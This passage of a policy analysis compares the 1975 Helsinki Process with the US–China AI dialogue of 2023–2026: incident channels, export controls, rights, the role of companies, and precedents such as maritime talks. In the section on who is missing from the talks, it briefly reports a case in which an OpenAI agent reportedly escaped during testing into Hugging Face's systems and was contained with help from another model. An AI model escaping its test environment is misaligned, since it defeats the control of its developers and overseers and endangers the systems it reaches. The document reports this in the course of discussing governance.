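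Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Track II talks with helping to prepare that meeting. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), blames mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. Even a short version of the CSCE's preparatory talks at Dipoli might have helped.

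In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, count this among the few results of the period. The agreement closely matches the Track II conclusion, but it can't be credited to the experts alone. The United States had already adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces an agreement later in 2024 to the Geneva meeting. The safest claim is that Track II tested the wording with Chinese experts before any official had to risk a refusal.

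The two governments then held no direct talks on AI safety for two years. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments again described different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes the ministry on promoting both the development and the governance of AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke more narrowly to CNBC about practices that would keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported.

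The first AI session took place in September 2026 at the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This gave the governments one agreed glossary term, though not the one the experts most needed.

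In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

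Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The mood was warm, but they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

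The newest result came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, at least on paper. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

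It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round they had planned for November. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should next take up what developers must do before releasing a system. A caption beside the article still described the round as scheduled for that month.

### What three AI baskets could hold

The official talks so far fall mostly within what Helsinki negotiators would have called Basket I. This report assembled the three baskets below. Some of their contents come from officials or published proposals, but no one else has put them together in this form.

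The **security and incidents** basket has the most published material. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and left specific problems for November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it suggests that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want a standing forum with regular meetings, modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks.

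A Helsinki-style version would add a right to ask questions, adapted from the Vienna Document. If engineers at a Chinese power company found an AI agent probing their network from American servers, Beijing could ask whether it belonged to the US government, a company that had lost control of it, or criminals. Washington would have 48 hours to answer. The answer might be false or incomplete, but if the US government had just discovered that a company had lost control of an AI system, it would have a quick way to tell Beijing.

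**Chips, trade and research.** This basket could build on existing research ties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers since it overtook Britain in 2017, although Americans write most of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors. The chip dispute is already on the leaders' agenda, though it is not formally part of the AI dialogue.

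The remaining contents have to be reconstructed. Modern equivalents of the Basket II promises might be notice before either government changes its export restrictions, published criteria for licences, and visas for scientists on an agreed list of safety projects. None of these would require Washington to sell China more chips. A bolder bargain would exchange chips for safety commitments, but Singer thinks the United States should reject such a deal.

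**Rights, surveillance and information** have received the least attention in published suggestions. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, which CSIS published in translation from Chinese, Tsinghua researchers prefer to discuss the social problems AI creates and its uses against crime and terrorism. These subjects touch on citizens' lives, but mostly from the point of view of the police, whereas the 1975 text covered what governments owed to families, journalists and readers.

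A basket closer to that text could contain promises not to use AI to track or harass critics living abroad, to label official AI-generated material aimed at the other country's public, and to let journalists and researchers study how AI systems affect people. The governments could also promise to tell citizens when an AI system has made an important decision about them, and to give them a way to challenge it. These items are invented for this sketch, and negotiators would probably weaken them to something like the "favourably consider" of 1975. Ferguson's essay also warns that public pressure can backfire. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose while Kissinger pressed for it quietly, and fell after Congress publicly made a trade deal depend on it.

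Most specialists who want US–China talks would not link the baskets. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and company documents to find subjects on which the two countries already have common ground. MacCarthy and Schonander go further in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want regular exchanges between government technical experts, and say these should not become a negotiation in which the two sides trade concessions. Helsinki worked through such trades. Looking for common ground is quicker and safer, but it leaves out anything that only one side wants, which in 1975 included most of Basket III.

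### Which Helsinki features the official channel has

| Helsinki feature | US–China AI channel in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rivals talk while they go on competing | Present, and both leaders say so openly |
| One agreed text, published in every country | Absent from the announced results, which each government has described in its own words |
| Several subjects tied together | Partial: AI has shared a negotiating round with trade, but neither side has announced a trade-off |
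| Rights and human contacts | Not among the announced subjects |
| Advance notice of specified activities | Absent: the planned channel is for incidents |
| Follow-up meetings | Partial: the governments arrange one round at a time |
| A role for neutral and smaller states | Absent |

A government would send an alert on the planned incident channel after something had gone wrong, whereas the CSCE's 1975 notices went out beforehand. That government may still be unsure what happened, and it has reasons to keep quiet. The channel therefore needs clear rules about when to use it even more than the CSCE's notices did, and the two governments have yet to publish any.

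The connection with trade is the most Helsinki-like feature, and it may be partly accidental. Treasury Secretary Bessent speaks for Washington on the AI dialogue, and China's commerce ministry announced the September session. Officials who handle both trade and AI could exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, but they could also let a tariff dispute stop the AI talks.

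## Where does the comparison fail?

Linking AI to trade would help only if each government wanted something the other was willing to give. In 1975 Moscow wanted the West to accept Europe's frontiers, and Western governments wanted commitments on human contacts. China's main demand today is that the United States relax its export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. But the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the September talks excluded those controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

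### What could the two sides trade?

Domino Theory reported in May 2026 that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening chip export controls in return for an AI safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that China built powerful AI despite them.

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Joe Biden, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks Beijing sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap, and he would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls. The AI company Anthropic also wants tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products with less testing. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group objects that Anthropic never explains why China would keep co-operating on safety while Washington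 tightened the controls. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects trading chips for safety and calls a broad AI détente neither realistic nor desirable. Singer thinks the two sides can now talk without such a trade because Chinese institutions have started to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. In their Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks. But they also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models, for instance by pressing Chinese companies to stop releasing them openly.

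A chips-for-safety deal would also be more lopsided than Helsinki. In 1975 the two sides mostly exchanged promises, whereas China would keep any chips it bought even if it later dropped its safety commitments, and the United States would struggle to check whether it had. Chips may also win fewer concessions than Mallaby hopes. Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, but in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne). More advanced chips would presumably appeal more to China, but Washington is most reluctant to sell those.

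In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian makes a smaller request, that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the Track II dialogue with Brookings, sees contradictions on both sides. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published an agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics.

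Washington did not follow this advice in November. On the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the next day (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Two days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and still agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. New restrictions therefore need not prevent agreement at a summit. But a general statement is easy to make, so the agreement is weak evidence that Beijing would share the details of an embarrassing accident.

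The best reply is that a Helsinki-style trade need not include chips. West Germany had already accepted the frontiers by treaty in 1970, so in 1975 the West was partly offering something it had largely conceded. Washington could also make an offer that would concede little, such as advance notice of new controls, which would partly meet Xiao's request. But the West could win concessions in 1975 because Moscow wanted the conference more than the West did. This time the United States proposed the alert system, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

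### Would China accept a human rights basket?

China would almost certainly not accept anything like Basket III of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders signed it because they expected it to do little harm, and Chinese leaders know that the Soviet Union later collapsed. According to leaked accounts of a speech in December 2012, soon after he took over the Communist Party, Xi blamed the collapse partly on Soviet communists losing their convictions. In Document No. 9, an internal circular of April 2013, the party told officials to resist "universal values", Western constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism. That list overlaps heavily with what the Helsinki groups in Eastern Europe were asking for.

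Neither the speech nor the circular shows that Chinese officials blame Helsinki in particular. Still, many of them would probably see an American proposal with Helsinki in its name as a plan to weaken the party. Many Western admirers add to this suspicion by praising the Final Act because they think it helped bring down communist governments.

Confidence-building measures need neither the name nor the basket, and dropping both would make agreement easier, but the subject could come up again when the two sides define "safety". Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China's early AI rules aimed to stop the technology from disrupting existing controls on information. If the two governments tried to agree on a general test for safe chatbots, a Chinese tester might fail a model for answering questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, while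 an American tester might fail one for refusing. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, thinks the two sides will never agree on censorship. Narrower tests, such as whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, mostly avoid the problem.

Xiao suggests that the governments could show goodwill on child protection, employment and education. These subjects are worth discussing, but they mainly concern how companies and markets affect people, whereas Basket III concerned how governments treated them. Dropping Basket III also removes a source of evidence. The Moscow Helsinki Group could report violations because its members knew the text and lived under the government that had signed it. A purely technical AI agreement would leave the checking to the two governments and perhaps their companies.

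### Who is missing from the talks?

The CSCE had 35 participants, including neutral states that drafted compromises, whereas the AI channel has two, and neither government is asking for more. Helsinki's signatories also commanded the armies they made promises about, but private companies build most frontier models. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which governments develop, own and guard. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis.

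Some company decisions already resemble foreign policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations strengthen their defences. According to Brookings, the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none from China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

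Companies may also be the first to handle an accident. Xiao describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. The two governments had not yet agreed on an incident channel, and one might not have helped much, since the people who understood the problem worked for the companies.

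Governments could bring those people in. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in their proposed forum's working groups. Singer wants American officials to work closely with developers, partly to avoid giving away trade secrets in technical talks, while staying aware of the companies' own interests. Kimmel suggests asking for public comments, as Washington did before setting up its new trade board with China. These steps would supply expertise, but committing companies to report anything would take domestic law.

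Middle powers could do some of what neutral states did in the Helsinki Process. Xiao wants meetings in third countries, where researchers could disagree openly without worrying that taking part would make future travel harder. A host such as Switzerland or Singapore could also maintain a shared glossary and circulate drafts that neither superpower wanted to propose itself.

McNamara sees a more active role for the European Union, drawing on a Cold War idea called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction. Under this approach, one power takes a voluntary step to reduce risk, then keeps trying to persuade its rivals to match it. McNamara thinks the EU is the AI power most likely to try this. It puts less weight on military advantage, and it would gain from a slower race because it is behind. But Washington and Beijing may feel little pressure to match a concession from the EU, since neither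 fears it as a competitor.

Countries that host data centres may have more leverage. The November US rule adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diverting chips. Those governments could require data centres on their territory to report serious AI incidents and pass the reports to both Washington and Beijing. Staying neutral would be hard, though. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which some in Washington see as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in 2024 without China.

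Talks between only two governments have one advantage: no third state can hold them up, as Malta did at the CSCE.

### Can diplomacy keep pace with the models?

The CSCE took 32 months from its first preparatory meeting to a signature. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) claims, in a passage about hacking, that AI models are doubling in capability every four months, and it concludes that there is no time for extended diplomacy. At that rate, capability would double eight times, a 256-fold increase, during a negotiation as long as the CSCE's. However, AI capability has no agreed unit, so the figure deserves little weight.

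Negotiators could finish a rule about a particular AI model after its developer had replaced it. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a version with additional safeguards, nine weeks later, on 9 June. Nine weeks into the Dipoli talks, the ambassadors were still negotiating their agenda. Three days after Fable's release, the US government restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use until the government relented. Models also change after release, as Singer notes, because developers update them and users discover new abilities.

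Slow talks also create suspicion. The institute points out that a government that thinks it is falling behind may see a safety dialogue as a delaying tactic. The leading government could worry that its rival will catch up while they talk. In the 1970s, neither side had much reason to think that three years of arguing over wording would decide the military balance.

The CSCE spent most of its time finding wording that 35 states could accept on nearly every subject in European politics. Two governments working on one procedure should be faster. Trump and Xi took only about four months to move from agreeing on a dialogue to agreeing on an incident channel, though it has no published rules. A duty to answer a rival's question within 48 hours would also still apply after many generations of models. The pace of AI development is therefore a serious objection to fixed capability thresholds and lists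 of dangerous models, but a much weaker one to rules for asking and answering questions.

### Would anyone answer the call?

CSCE meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the suppression of Solidarity. China has tended to cut contact with the United States when tensions rise. In 2022 it suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. Kimmel recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI hotline could fail in the same way.

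In 2026 Kimmel surveyed seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

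Both groups broadly agreed that co-operation would be valuable. They differed much more on whether it would work. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were:

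- AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The survey had only 13 respondents, whom Kimmel found through professional contacts and referrals, so it cannot establish what specialists in general think. The first group also included no Chinese officials, whose view of feasibility matters at least as much. The gap between the groups is still plausible, because people who have negotiated with Beijing have seen talks collapse over unrelated disputes, while Track II participants mostly talk to Chinese experts who want dialogue on the subject to succeed.

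The best reply to this pessimism is that suspended talks have often resumed. Xiao's suggestion of emergency contacts between the relevant agencies might also help. A call between technical officials is less political than one between defence ministers, so Beijing may find it easier to answer.

### Three narrower precedents

Several proposals avoid some of these difficulties because they are less ambitious than the Helsinki Process. Godek and Elmgren base theirs on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a forum for discussing naval and air safety. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the two countries' defence ministries signed its charter in January 1998, and they use its meetings to review safety incidents and the rules for encounters between their forces. In an AI version, the two sides would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for reporting incidents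 to each other and review those incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

The maritime record only partly supports them. In December 2020 Chinese officers did not join a scheduled video meeting, The Diplomat (2020) reported. China cut off the talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in April 2024, according to Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024). The two sides met again in November 2025 (Ships & Ports, *US, China Hold Maritime Security Talks in Hawaii*). The forum has lasted for more than 25 years, but it has been least dependable when relations were worst. An AI forum equally prone to interruption could still produce useful definitions in quiet years. But it would lack the CSCE's linkage between subjects, so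 neither side would have a way to get something that only it wants.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union went further by giving naval commanders rules to follow. It barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it required their governments to warn mariners three to five days before dangerous activities at sea. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, and continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

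Xiao proposes something similar for AI, with protected categories of critical infrastructure and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. The two governments might agree, for instance, to keep AI agents out of the control systems of each other's dams. But a warship flies a flag and has a captain under orders, while an AI agent on rented servers may have neither. Such rules also wouldn't restrict the development of dangerous models.

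Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" requires the least agreement. Each government would make AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. They would meet to share methods of testing for dangerous abilities and to learn how seriously the other takes each risk. Sheehan would favour techniques that improve safety much more than capability, and gives the example of one that makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Over several meetings, American officials could judge whether their Chinese counterparts had thought hard about a danger, without having to believe their assurances.

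Sheehan would walk away if China wanted only to exchange safety promises for chips, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make AI safe. His approach gives up any leverage over a government that decides safety is not worth the sacrifice, and he accepts that the approach may not be enough.

| Difficulty | Maritime-style forum | Incidents at Sea rules | AI safety in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
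| No obvious trade | Avoids it | Avoids it, since both accept the same rules | Avoids it |
| Human rights | Avoids it | Avoids it | Mostly avoids it, if tests stay away from political content |
| Companies and other states | Partly: brings in companies but not other states | Does not avoid it | Partly: private experts can meet separately |
| Pace | Partly: regular meetings can update definitions | Partly: rules of conduct can outlast particular models | Largely avoids it, with no text to renegotiate |
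| Broken contact | Does not avoid it | Uncertain: the Soviet record was good, but China's habits differ | Largely avoids it, because work at home continues |

### Talking without signing

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before the May 2026 summit, backs talks but warns against signing anything. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and its other members had planned their fleets around those limits when Japan pulled out in 1934. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built an enormous weapons programme. R Street argues that an AI agreement could fail in both ways, because a government could not tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one.

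The biological example is the stronger of the two. Poor verification does not explain much of the naval treaty's failure, because Japan left openly and rivals could count battleships. Kimmel cites a closer case for AI, the 2015 promise by Xi and Obama that neither government would support cyber theft for commercial gain. It soon broke down, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

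R Street's argument counts against a treaty that would cap training or restrict models, but much less against Helsinki's confidence-building measures, which were not legally binding and did not cap forces. R Street itself supports voluntary norms and crisis channels, and cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as a success. But refusing to sign even a political text would leave citizens without the kind of published promise that the Moscow Helsinki Group used against its own government.
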